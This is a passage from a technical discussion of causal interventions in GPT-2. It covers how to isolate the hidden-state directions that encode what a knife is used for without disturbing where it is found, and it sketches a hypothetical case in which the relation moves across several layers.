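- The results hold for other wordings and answer formats, and the same intervention, with similar completeness, has much smaller effects at other layers.

The requirement that AtLocation stay unchanged is especially hard to meet. In GPT-2, the hidden state at "knife" is identical in "A knife is used for" and "A knife is found in". Replacing the whole state or the whole update would probably change both answers, because it replaces information about the object in general. The researcher has to isolate the directions that concern use. Mueller and colleagues point out that finding such directions usually takes an additional tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. The intervention then depends on a probe or something similar, and needs the same controls.

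The tests may well show that no single layer meets all these conditions. For example, UsedFor might become readable at "knife" gradually over layers 3 to 6, and attention might copy it to the last token over layers 7 to 9. After layer 9, changes at "knife" might have no effect, even though the accuracy of a probe there could still peak at layer 11. In that case, describing the route from "knife" to the last token would be more accurate than naming one layer as the site.
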